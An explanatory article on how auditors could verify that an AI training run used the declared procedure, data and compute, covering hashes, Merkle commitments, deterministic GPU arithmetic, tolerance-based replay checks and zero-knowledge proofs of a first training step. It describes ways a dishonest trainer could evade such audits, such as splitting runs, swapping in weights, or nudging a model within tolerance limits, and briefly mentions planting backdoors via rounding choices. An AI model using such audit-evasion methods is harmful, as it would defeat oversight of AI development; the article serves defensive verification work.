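# Verifying that an AI training run was performed as claimed

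## What it means to verify a training run

Verifying a training run means checking a developer's claims about the procedure, data and amount of computing it used to train an AI model. The simplest check is to train the model again and compare the results. This is hardly possible for the largest models, because the checker would need the developer's secret data and design, as well as enough money and chips to repeat the run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites published estimates that one run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, costs $60 million to $120 million. The paper gives the fullest design so far for an audit that tests small, randomly chosen parts of a run instead, but nobody has built the system.

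In such an audit, the trainer runs the training and makes a claim about it, and the auditor checks the claim. Cryptographers call them the prover and the verifier. The auditor might be a regulator or another government under a treaty. Either way, the trainer will want to keep its data, its model's design and the finished model secret, so the audit can't rely on the trainer handing everything over.

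### One training step

A neural network is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeating one routine. The computer passes a batch of examples forward through the model to get predictions and measures how wrong they are with a single number, the loss. It then works backward through the formula to find how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. Finally, a rule called the optimizer shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One forward pass, one backward pass and one update make a training step, and a large run consists of thousands or millions of steps.

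A model with a single weight, w, can illustrate the arithmetic of a training step. The model predicts w × x, and w starts at 2. For an example with x = 3 and a correct answer of 12, it predicts 6. If the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 36 and its gradient is 2 × (6 − 12) × 3 = −36. An optimizer that subtracts one hundredth of the gradient from w changes it from 2 to 2.36. The model then predicts 7.08 for the same example, which is closer to 12.

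Optimizers used in practice usually keep information from earlier steps. Adam, a common one, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the next change to that weight. Two runs with the same weights and the same next batch will therefore end up with different weights if these averages, called the optimizer state, differ. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and whatever else the trainer needs to resume training exactly, including the optimizer state, the current position in the data and the state of any random number generators. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring the chips used in large training runs, counts the optimizer state as part of each checkpoint. Checkpoints are large. At two bytes each, 405 billion weights alone take up about 810 gigabytes.

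Write S<sub>t</sub> for everything in the checkpoint after step t, B<sub>t</sub> for the next batch and F for the procedure. Then a whole run is one equation applied over and over:

S<sub>t+1</sub> = F(S<sub>t</sub>, B<sub>t</sub>)

Auditing a run in parts depends on this structure. Anyone who has S<sub>t</sub>, B<sub>t</sub> and F can check S<sub>t+1</sub> without knowing the other steps, provided the trainer cannot change the values after learning which step the auditor will check.

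### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

A cryptographic hash function provides that guarantee. It turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the case of the widely used SHA-256. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs that share one. A trainer that publishes the hash of a file has therefore made a commitment. It can keep the file private for months, and when it finally opens the file, anyone can hash it and see that it is the original. (If outsiders could guess the contents, the trainer first adds a long random number to the file, so that they cannot confirm a guess by hashing it.)

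One hash over a whole dataset has a drawback, because checking a single example would mean opening all of them. A Merkle tree avoids this. Take four items d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>4</sub>, let H be the hash function, and let ‖ mean "joined end to end":

- h<sub>1</sub> = H(d<sub>1</sub>), h<sub>2</sub> = H(d<sub>2</sub>), h<sub>3</sub> = H(d<sub>3</sub>), h<sub>4</sub> = H(d<sub>4</sub>)
- a = H(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ h<sub>2</sub>), b = H(h<sub>3</sub> ‖ h<sub>4</sub>)
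- root = H(a ‖ b)

The trainer publishes only the root. If the auditor later asks for the third item, the trainer hands over d<sub>3</sub> and two hashes, h<sub>4</sub> and a. The auditor hashes d<sub>3</sub> to get h<sub>3</sub>, combines it with h<sub>4</sub> to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with the published root. A different d<sub>3</sub> would lead to a different root. The auditor never sees the other three items. Each doubling of the tree adds one hash to the path, so a tree over a billion numbers needs a path of only about thirty hashes.

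The auditor does see d<sub>3</sub>, which may be secret. A zero-knowledge proof removes that last disclosure. It is a cryptographic proof that a computation, here the walk up the tree, was done correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the values involved.

None of this ties the published root to any actual training, because a trainer could commit to one dataset and train on another. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues likewise write that, without further proof, the opening commitment in their own scheme would be "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work".

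### What a trainer can claim

Five basic claims are open to checking:

- the procedure, meaning the model's architecture, the precision of its arithmetic, the optimizer and its settings
- the starting weights
- the data, including which examples went into which batch and in what order
- the number of steps
- the total computing, usually counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications)

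Other claims follow from these. Anyone who knows the procedure and the number of steps can calculate the total compute by multiplication. A trainer can also claim that the run had no reinforcement-learning phase, or that a public classifier flags less than a stated fraction of the dataset.

Shavit gave the most careful definition of what proving such an account requires. The training transcript is T = {M, D, W}, where M holds the settings needed to reproduce the run (including the random seed), D is the ordered sequence of batches, and W is a set of checkpoints saved during training. A *proof of training transcript* is a pair of protocols, one that the trainer follows to train and report, and one that the auditor follows to check the transcript. The auditor must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ<sub>1</sub>, and the check must take no more than time J. Forgery must also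 be slow, so no method that runs in less than time F may produce a false transcript that the auditor accepts with probability above 1 − δ<sub>2</sub>.

A transcript counts as false only if its data differ from the true data by at least δ<sub>3</sub> insertions and deletions, or its settings differ by at least δ<sub>4</sub> on some measure of distance. A trainer can therefore add fewer than δ<sub>3</sub> undeclared examples without making the transcript false under this definition, so the choice of δ<sub>3</sub> determines how much undeclared data the scheme tolerates. F also needs to be large, because Shavit assumes that a trainer hiding a forbidden run might willingly pay double the cost of the run to disguise it. Shavit leaves the search for a protocol that is both efficient and provably secure to later work.

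A perfect proof of a transcript would show how a model was trained, but not whether it is safe to use, since a trainer can follow a declared procedure exactly and still produce a dangerous model. It also would not show that the trainer did nothing else. Shavit remarks that companies which disclose hashed transcripts would not prove that they "*hadn't also* trained undisclosed models". To rule that out, an inspector needs to account for the chips, and much of Shavit's proposal concerns a registry of chip owners and spot checks on the hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify an international agreement likewise starts from where the chips are and how their owners use them. Showing that customers are using the model from the verified run also requires evidence from the machines that serve them.

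### The full claim and the sampled claim

The full claim about a run is that S<sub>t+1</sub> = F(S<sub>t</sub>, B<sub>t</sub>) held at every step, from the committed starting weights to the final ones, on the committed data. A sampled audit shows only that the equation, or parts of it, held at the steps the auditor checked, and supports a probabilistic claim about the rest.

The strength of that statement depends on how many steps the trainer falsified. Suppose a run has a million steps and the auditor checks 500 of them at random, with a check that never errs. If one step in a hundred is false, the auditor will find at least one false step with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99.3%. If only one step in the whole run is false, the chance of finding it is one in 2,000. One false step can matter a great deal, because a trainer could train a model elsewhere on forbidden data, swap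 in its weights at a single step and continue honestly from there. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rightly describe the steps as links in a chain from the first weights to the last, and the auditor can know that the chain is whole only by checking every link.

### Kinds of false claim

The trainer in this literature is a "covert adversary", a term Shavit borrows from cryptography. It may break the rules if it benefits from doing so, but only if it can still appear to comply. There are four main kinds of false claim it makes.

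The party reporting a training run may have done less training than it claims. A contractor paid to train a model could stop early or start from somebody else's weights, and keep the money it saved. A state could exaggerate the size of a permitted run to explain why its chips were busy.

A training run may have used undeclared data. Shavit gives text containing code for exploiting security flaws as an example of data that a rule might cover. Some of the batches could have been changed even if the declared dataset is genuine and the declared number of steps is correct.

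A developer may have used more computing than it declares. It has an obvious incentive to do so where a legal duty applies only to runs above a certain size. One trick is to report a long run as several short ones, passing off the final weights of each as the random starting weights of the next. Shavit proposes requiring that starting weights come from a known random generator and a short seed, so that the auditor can regenerate them.

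The trainer may also have invented the record, so that the checkpoints, batches and hashes all agree with each other but describe a run that never happened. Commitments don't prevent this by themselves, because the trainer produces all of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want an independent record from a network tap, a device under the auditor's control that records the traffic between the trainer's machines.

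### Why self-reporting is the present position

In the European Union, legal duties already depend on a training figure that outsiders cannot check. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated version as at 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations in total. Unless its provider can persuade the Commission otherwise, such a model is classed as having "systemic risk" and the provider takes on extra duties. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, nearly four times the threshold.

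The figure comes from the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) accepts any method of estimating the computing that the provider, in its "best judgement", considers accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, though it expects the provider to record its assumptions in writing. A provider could honestly report 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold.

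Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and everything else the provider's own employees can reach. But weights do not directly show how many operations were used to train them, and the provider itself writes the technical documentation on data and computing described in the Commission's *General FAQ*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet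 asked for technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It too relied on what trainers reported, and the government revoked it in January 2025.

The problem is harder between states, since neither side will take the other's word. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 with no verification regime, as the example to avoid. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) adds a commercial motive. Customers can more easily trust a company that can prove what it did without revealing its secrets, which makes them more willing to buy from it.

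### From proof-of-learning to the designs of 2026

Technical work on verifying training began as a way to settle who owns a model. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves checkpoints during training and a checker reruns a few of the stretches between them. Other researchers soon found ways to fool it. In 2023 Shavit adapted the idea for regulation, where the opponent is harder to catch because it knows its model's true history and wants to hide it. He suggested that trainers commit to their data and settings before they start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues build on such commitments, adding the network tap and zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen parts of the computation. They expect a working proof of concept within about 36 months, which is a bold estimate because, by their own account, nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward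 pass for a model of even a million weights. Their design also covers only the initial training of dense models (those that use all their weights on every input), so it leaves out reinforcement learning. Other work is at an earlier stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, still lists evidence about training, such as the amount of computing used, as a direction for future research.

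### The order of work

An audit of this kind has six stages:

1. The trainer makes its training steps repeatable, so that a replay (running part of the training again from a checkpoint) gives the same result, ideally bit-exact, with no rounding differences at all.
2. Before the run, the trainer publishes commitments to its procedure, data and starting weights.
3. The auditor picks a small batch at random from the committed data, and the trainer proves that one training step on it followed the committed procedure. This is the initial proof.
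4. During the run, the trainer publishes Merkle roots of its intermediate results, while the network tap keeps its own record.
5. Once the record is frozen, the auditor reveals the audit seed, a random value that decides which parts to challenge. The trainer must prove that each of those parts is correct, whether it is a single operation or a full step.
6. The auditor separates hardware faults from cheating and reaches a verdict, stated with a miss probability: the chance that an audit of this size would pass a run containing a given deviation from what the trainer committed to.

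## Making a training step repeatable

A replay can check a training step only if the same inputs give the same result each time. On ordinary training hardware they often don't, and two honest runs of a step from the same checkpoint and batch can produce weights that differ in their last few bits. This is a serious problem when the weights are hashed, because changing one bit produces a completely different hash. An honest trainer could then fail an audit of its own run, because the values it recomputes for a challenge would not match the Merkle roots it published during training.

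### Why honest runs differ

Computers do most training arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Every addition rounds its result to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, has an extreme example with three numbers:

- (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> = 0
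- 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) = 0.1

Next to 10<sup>20</sup>, 0.1 is too small to register, so it survives only if the two large numbers cancel before it joins the sum.

The differences in training are usually tiny, but rounding can enlarge them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders, using 32-bit numbers, produces totals that differ by about two millionths. But the totals lie where 16-bit rounding changes direction, so one rounds to 23.390625 and the other to 23.375, a gap about 8,000 times as large. Large training runs round this way constantly because they commonly store values in 16 bits and add them in 32.

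A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, runs thousands of threads in parallel, and the order of additions can vary in several places:

- **The backward pass through attention.** Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in a text. On the way back, many groups of threads contribute to the same gradient. If each adds its share as soon as it finishes, small differences in timing decide the order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, traces nondeterminism in training to this kind of unordered addition.
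- **Matrix libraries.** Each entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. NVIDIA's library, cuBLAS, has several algorithms for computing it, and they group the terms differently.
- **Communication between chips.** When each chip holds part of a sum, a communication library such as NVIDIA's NCCL combines the parts, and its settings affect the order.

Fixing the random seed does not remove these differences. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its training software, treats seeded runs, which are easy to set up, and bitwise determinism as separate goals. Results also depend on the type of chip. Srivastava and colleagues used the same software version, seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and the weights still drifted apart as training went on. Chips with different numbers of processing units and different amounts of fast memory divide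 the same job differently. Repeated runs on one type of GPU did match, so it is much easier for a trainer to replay a run on its own hardware than for an auditor to replay it on a different type.

### Forcing exact results on one type of chip

The direct remedy is to choose software that always adds in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s, a type of NVIDIA data-center GPU. They switched on the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention program, made cuBLAS always use the same algorithm, and had NCCL combine results in a fixed order. The slowdown grew with sequence length, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each training example.

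| Sequence length | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Matrix multiplication accounted for about 0.8% and communication for almost nothing. The rest came from attention, whose backward pass takes 23–82% longer in deterministic mode when timed alone. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a target of less than 5% slowdown for that pass at 8,192 tokens and above. They cite a newer scheduling method, DASH, that runs 1.28 times as fast as the usual deterministic mode. That speedup is not enough to meet the target at the upper end of the 23–82% range.

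These timings cover only one way of dividing a model among chips, fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores a slice of the weights and processes its own examples. Frontier runs often add tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications across the chips inside one machine. The chips must then add their partial results at every layer. In the team's tests, NCCL's usual method for this was not deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes. Two other settings gave exact results, but one lost 64% of the communication bandwidth and the other 89%, which the team calls unusable.

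It is unclear how much this would slow a whole run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that the setting with the 64% loss could add 6–10% to the time per step, but that the effect is probably small in practice because chips can compute while they communicate. As evidence for a small effect, they give the example of a 100-megabyte message, which takes about 0.6 milliseconds. But the usual method only fails for larger messages, and the example doesn't show that the effect would be small for those. They propose a custom program that does the additions for a machine's eight chips in a fixed order. They expect it to recover the lost speed, but nobody has tested it in a full run.

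The larger uncertainty is scale. The timings come from eight chips, and the tests of communication between machines used only two. The paper extrapolates its range of 1.6–8.2%, in both model size and number of chips, to a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, which used 16,384 H100s. A replay on fewer machines would also have to reproduce the order in which the original cluster combined its results.

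### Exact results across different chips

An auditor may not own the same chips as the trainer, or may not trust them. In an early solution by Srivastava and colleagues, both parties compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the differences between their GPUs' results. The trainer also keeps a log of how it rounded.

Rounding does not remove every difference between the trainer's and the auditor's results. Suppose for simplicity that both round to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 and the auditor's computes 2.5001, they get 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records "down", and the auditor follows the record and also gets 2. However, if the trainer has 2.0001 and the auditor has 1.9999, both would normally round to 2, but an auditor who followed the record "down" would get 1. To avoid this, the trainer records a direction only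 when its value is far enough from the rounded number, and otherwise records that the auditor should round normally.

The method gave identical weights for every pairing of three GPU types, when training ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Each GPT-2 step needed a log of 18–20 megabytes after compression. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, so almost all of the log was unnecessary, but the trainer could not predict which values would need correcting.

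The log also gives the trainer a little room to cheat. A trainer that knows the auditor's type of GPU can find n values close to a rounding boundary and choose among up to 2<sup>n</sup> slightly different models, all of which would pass the audit. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer cannot use these small choices to plant an arbitrary backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers), because the data and settings still have to be correct. They leave a full analysis to later work.

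Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, criticize the rounding logs for assuming that differences between GPUs always stay within the extra digits, which nobody has guaranteed. Their own software library, RepOps, does without a log by fixing the order of operations on every chip. To multiply matrices A and B, a computer calculates each entry of the result as

C<sub>ij</sub> = A<sub>i1</sub>B<sub>1j</sub> + A<sub>i2</sub>B<sub>2j</sub> + … + A<sub>iK</sub>B<sub>Kj</sub>

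Different entries do not affect each other, so RepOps lets the chip calculate them in parallel and in any order. Within one entry, RepOps always adds the terms in order from 1 to K. Chips that follow the same standard for floating-point arithmetic then get the same bits, however many processing units they have.

RepOps slows training much more than making it repeatable on a single type of chip does. Multiplying large matrices took about 35% longer than with NVIDIA's own software on a T4 GPU and 60–70% longer on an RTX 3090. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer on an A100. RepOps also works only with 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU at a time. Arun and colleagues expect the same principle to extend to many GPUs but have not built that version, so no one has yet demonstrated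 exact replay across different chips for anything like a frontier run.

### Deterministic software in production

Some developers already make training exactly repeatable because they find it useful. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek built deterministic programs for its whole pipeline "with minimal performance overhead" to help debug, analyze unstable training and make later training stages behave consistently. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Michigan and ByteDance, uses bitwise comparison to debug language-model training in production. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on text it has just generated, tiny mismatches between the generation software and the training software can make the process unstable. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source reinforcement-learning run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which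 the results from the two match bit for bit. An audit that requires determinism adds less to the costs of developers who want it anyway.

Published overheads for making inference (running a finished model) repeatable are higher. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34.35%, down from 61.5% in the Thinking Machines version. Those systems provide a stronger property called batch invariance, which means that a request gets the same result whatever other requests the computer processes with it. A server needs this because its batches change with traffic. A replay of a training step uses the original batch, so it doesn't need batch invariance and can avoid that part of the overhead.

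*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), an article on reproducible AI systems, concludes that bit-exact results for large models are a "tractable engineering problem". The problem is still large, because one varying component anywhere in the software stack is enough to break exactness. The stack includes the framework, the matrix and communication libraries, the compiler, any custom programs for single operations and the data pipeline. Some operations have no deterministic version, and a trainer often cannot fix a vendor's proprietary software.

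A software update can also break exactness without any visible error, because compilers rearrange arithmetic to make it faster and a new version may rearrange it differently. DeepSeek writes many of its GPU programs in a language called TileLang, and its engineers aligned the TileLang compiler's rules with those of NVIDIA's compiler to avoid unintended bit-level differences. A trainer therefore has to freeze its software for the whole run or test it again after every change, and must keep each old version for as long as an auditor might ask for a replay. DeepSeek's experience is good evidence that a skilled developer can do this for its own system, but weaker evidence for a rule covering every developer and training method.

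### Accepting small differences

The alternative is to let honest replays differ and work out how large the differences should be. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The run is divided into intervals of up to a few thousand steps, and the trainer saves and commits to a checkpoint at the end of each. A committee of auditors then replays randomly selected intervals from their starting checkpoints. To discourage cheating, the trainer puts down a deposit, which it loses if it fails the audit.

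The auditors compare gradients rather than weights. At the end of an interval they have two sets of weights, one from the trainer's checkpoint and one from their own replay. They calculate the gradient for each on the same batch. If g<sub>j</sub> and g′<sub>j</sub> are the two values for weight number j, the absolute and relative differences are

d<sub>j</sub> = |g<sub>j</sub> − g′<sub>j</sub>|

r<sub>j</sub> = d<sub>j</sub> / (max(|g<sub>j</sub>|, |g′<sub>j</sub>|) + ε)

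where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

To measure how large the differences normally are, an honest party must first run a short stretch of the same training and replay it on several types of GPU. For each weight, the party records the largest difference seen in any replay. It then calculates a series of percentiles of these differences, from the 1st to the 100th, and sets the limit at each percentile to three times the honest value. An interval fails if its differences exceed the limit at any percentile, in either absolute or relative terms.

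Su and colleagues chose this test because simpler ones can miss cheating. Common operations such as capping large gradients can shrink a deviation's effect on the weights. A single distance computed over all the weights can also miss a large change to only a few of them.

Their calibration used ten GPU types, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and covered two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. To measure false rejections, they set the limits from the first 100 steps and then checked the next 3,000 honest steps. Even without the safety factor of three, the worst rate was 0.433%. They also reused limits, with the safety factor, after changing the dataset, the verifying GPU, the input length or the layers being trained. The rate then averaged 0.055%, and the worst was 1.1%, when they applied limits from a mathematics dataset to a set of general instructions. If that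 worst per-interval rate held independently for each of 25 audited intervals, an honest trainer would have about a 24% chance of at least one false rejection.

The team then tested five kinds of cheating:

- leaving out one-tenth of each batch
- reusing an old gradient instead of computing a new one
- computing in 16 bits while claiming 32
- altering the input, for example by changing one token or 10% of the pixels
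- adding a small push toward a chosen wrong answer, as large as the limits allow

The test caught every instance of the first four, at interval lengths from 1 to 4,000 steps. In the single-step tests, the differences averaged between about 700 and 2.4 million times the limit, so these cases were easy to catch.

The deliberate push is a harder test because the cheater knows the limits and stays inside them. Su and colleagues picked 100 examples that each model answered correctly by a narrow margin, and trained for 100 steps with a push toward the second-best answer. With no limits on the push, this changed 86% of the answers of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and all of the answers of the other two models tested. Within OVIG's limits, it changed none. A check based on the overall distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, did much worse with long intervals. With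 intervals of 2,000 steps, every attack on Qwen3-4B passed this check.

The small push that OVIG allows could still build up over a longer run. In the Qwen3-4B test, it closed about 1/70,000 of the typical gap between the best answer and the second-best. If the effect kept adding up at that rate, the cheater would need around 7 million steps to change a typical answer. This is reassuring for short fine-tuning jobs, although the effect of a cleverer attack might build up faster.

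OVIG's reported overhead is 14.3% for auditing 5% of the run in intervals of 2,000 steps. This is not comparable with the 1.6–8.2% for deterministic training, because OVIG's figure includes the committee's replays but leaves out calibration, while the other measures only how much the training itself slows down. OVIG's figure also comes from a small job, fine-tuning 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights on one consumer GPU, with the overhead modeled for a run of a million steps.

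Su and colleagues claim to detect only "gradient-visible deviations", which push the gradients past the limit. They exclude direct attacks on the optimizer state, which could matter a great deal in a large run that uses Adam. They also warn that the limits may stop working after a substantial change to the model, software or hardware. The system needs honest calibration and an honest committee majority, and it gives the trainer no privacy during an audit.

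### Choosing between exactness and tolerance

Making results exactly repeatable slows training, while allowing a tolerance means that some deviations can go undetected. The two approaches also differ in what the trainer must reveal. With exact results, the auditor can compare hashes without seeing the underlying values. Checking against a tolerance requires the values themselves, or a proof about them, because hashes show only whether the data are identical, not how close they are. OVIG therefore suits a customer who already knows the data and is having an open model fine-tuned on whatever GPUs are available. For a secret frontier run, exact repeatability seems better, provided that the slowdown stays at a few percent at scale.

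A trainer that chooses exact repeatability must fix the order of additions before training starts. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the private description of the training procedure specifies the type of chip, the matrix algorithm, the version of the attention program, the order of additions within a chip and the order in which chips combine their results. Chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel differ in how they group additions, round numbers and treat very small numbers, so for now engineers must build a separate version of the proof system's arithmetic check for each type.

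## Committing to the run and proving its first step

Once its training steps are exactly repeatable, a trainer can promise in advance what those steps will be. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it does this by publishing one short value before the run:

h = H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(W<sub>0</sub>) )

As before, H is a hash function and ‖ means "joined end to end". W<sub>0</sub> is the starting weights, and the specification is a private, machine-readable description of one complete training step. The specification is small enough to process in full inside a proof, so a plain hash is enough for it. The dataset and the weights are much too large for that, so the trainer uses Merkle roots, which allow it to open a single example, or the weights of a single layer, without processing the rest. The trainer can add a fourth item for declared limits, such as a maximum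 amount of computing.

The auditor sees only hashes, although it can work out the number of layers from the record that the trainer publishes during the run. An outsider who guessed the whole specification could confirm the guess by hashing it. The formula adds no random number to prevent this, but the specification includes the random seeds for training, which make the specification impractical to guess if they are long and secret.

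### What the specification has to fix

The specification must allow only one result for any given weights, optimizer state and batch. Otherwise the trainer could pick any of several results afterward and claim that it followed the procedure.

| Item | Contents | What its absence would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Every operation in the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, with its dimensions | Extra layers or operations that the auditor doesn't know about |
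| Optimizer | The update rule, such as Adam | Different new weights from the same gradient |
| Precision | Number formats, rounding rule, type of chip | Cheaper arithmetic that the trainer passes off as rounding differences |
| Order of additions | The order within each chip | A choice among results that differ in their last bits |
| Batches | Batch size and the seed for shuffling the data | Steering the model by choosing the order of examples |
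| Other random seeds | For example, the seed for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training | Repeating a random choice until the result is convenient |
| Communication | How the chips divide the model and in what order they combine their sums | More freedom in the last bits, and a mismatch with the network tap |
| Recording points | The intermediate results that the trainer will hash during the run | Leaving out results that would expose a deviation |

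The trainer publishes the number of steps and the training schedule. A public program then checks the run against the private specification and rejects any operation outside a fixed vocabulary. The same program works for every model, so auditors need to inspect it only once.

The specification lists the backward pass explicitly because it involves different calculations from the forward pass. If a layer multiplies its inputs A by its weights B to get C, the backward pass needs two more matrix products:

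- gradient of A = (gradient of C) × B<sup>T</sup>
- gradient of B = A<sup>T</sup> × (gradient of C)

(The T means that rows and columns are swapped.) The published list of fields has no separate entry for the loss, although a different loss would change every gradient. Su and colleagues explicitly name the loss, the data preprocessing and the stopping rule in their system for outsourced fine-tuning.

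A trainer that can choose the batch order after seeing the weights has a lot of control over the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) discusses attacks in which a trainer that knows the current weights makes up a batch, or rearranges real examples, so that the gradient pushes the weights in a chosen direction, such as toward a model it has already trained on other data. A trainer that fixes the order before seeing any of the weights can't do this.

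Records of batch order can also be wrong when nobody is trying to cheat. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked several variants of Pythia-160M, a small public language model. Three of them supposedly shared the original's starting weights and used seeds 1 to 3 for the order of the data. The starting weights did match, but the data orders matched neither the original's nor those of the other variants that supposedly used the same seeds. A single check against a commitment to the batches themselves could have exposed the error.

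The specification should also cover every random component of the run, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that their design certifies nothing about any that are left out. The training seeds, which the trainer needs from the start, are separate from the audit seed.

Developers write training code in frameworks such as PyTorch, so someone has to translate the code into a specification. Building an automatic converter is still an open problem for this design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that conversion errors would only make honest trainers' proofs fail and would not help a cheater.

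Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid the translation by publishing a hash of the compiled program that performs the update. The compiled formats they use keep no hidden state between steps, so an auditor can replay a step exactly. They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and training took at most 1.19 times as long in their 2-billion-parameter reference run. But their auditor receives the full starting weights and optimizer state. The auditor also can't learn what the program does from its hash, whereas a structured specification lets a trainer prove selected facts about its procedure and keep the rest secret.

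### The initial proof

A trainer could publish a perfectly good specification and then run something else. The initial proof is the first check that the specification describes a computation the trainer can really perform:

1. After the trainer has published h, the auditor sends it a list of random positions in the dataset.
2. The trainer collects the examples at those positions into a batch, in a fixed order.
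3. Starting from W<sub>0</sub>, it runs one full training step on the batch: the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. This gives new weights, W<sub>1</sub>.
4. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that every example was at its stated position in the committed dataset, and that the committed procedure turns W<sub>0</sub> and this batch into W<sub>1</sub>.
5. The auditor checks the proof, and W<sub>1</sub> becomes the first link in the public record of the run.

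Suppose the model with a single weight starts at 2, the specified optimizer subtracts one hundredth of the gradient, and the auditor's random position holds the example x = 3 with the correct answer 12. The only acceptable new weight is then 2.36. If the trainer's real code subtracts two hundredths of the gradient, it gets 2.72, and the trainer cannot prove that the committed procedure produced that weight.

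The auditor waits for the commitment before drawing the batch, because a trainer that knew the batch beforehand could put harmless examples at those positions or adjust the procedure until this one step looked right. Drawing the positions at random makes such preparation infeasible. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, it processed about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 7.6 billion sequences of 2,048 tokens, and there are more than 10<sup>1,000</sup> ways to draw 128 of those sequences. The trainer also can't swap in a more convenient batch after the draw, because the substitute examples would not match the Merkle root.

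The draw also tests whether the trainer has its data. If it filled 5% of the tree with meaningless hashes, hoping to add the examples later, 128 random picks would hit at least one of those hashes with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>128</sup>, or about 99.9%.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) uses the same order of events to audit finished models. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. If the trainer knew the texts before committing, it could train the model to do well on them. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The proof is this fast partly because it leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer, which the initial proof has to include. It therefore doesn't show how the trainer produced the model. Earlier systems have proved training steps with a backward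 pass, but only after converting the values to fixed-point numbers, which behave like whole numbers. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use.

A mathematical proof doesn't show which machines did the work. So in the formal version of the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the proof must match the traffic that the network tap records during the first step. This ties the step to the cluster under audit.

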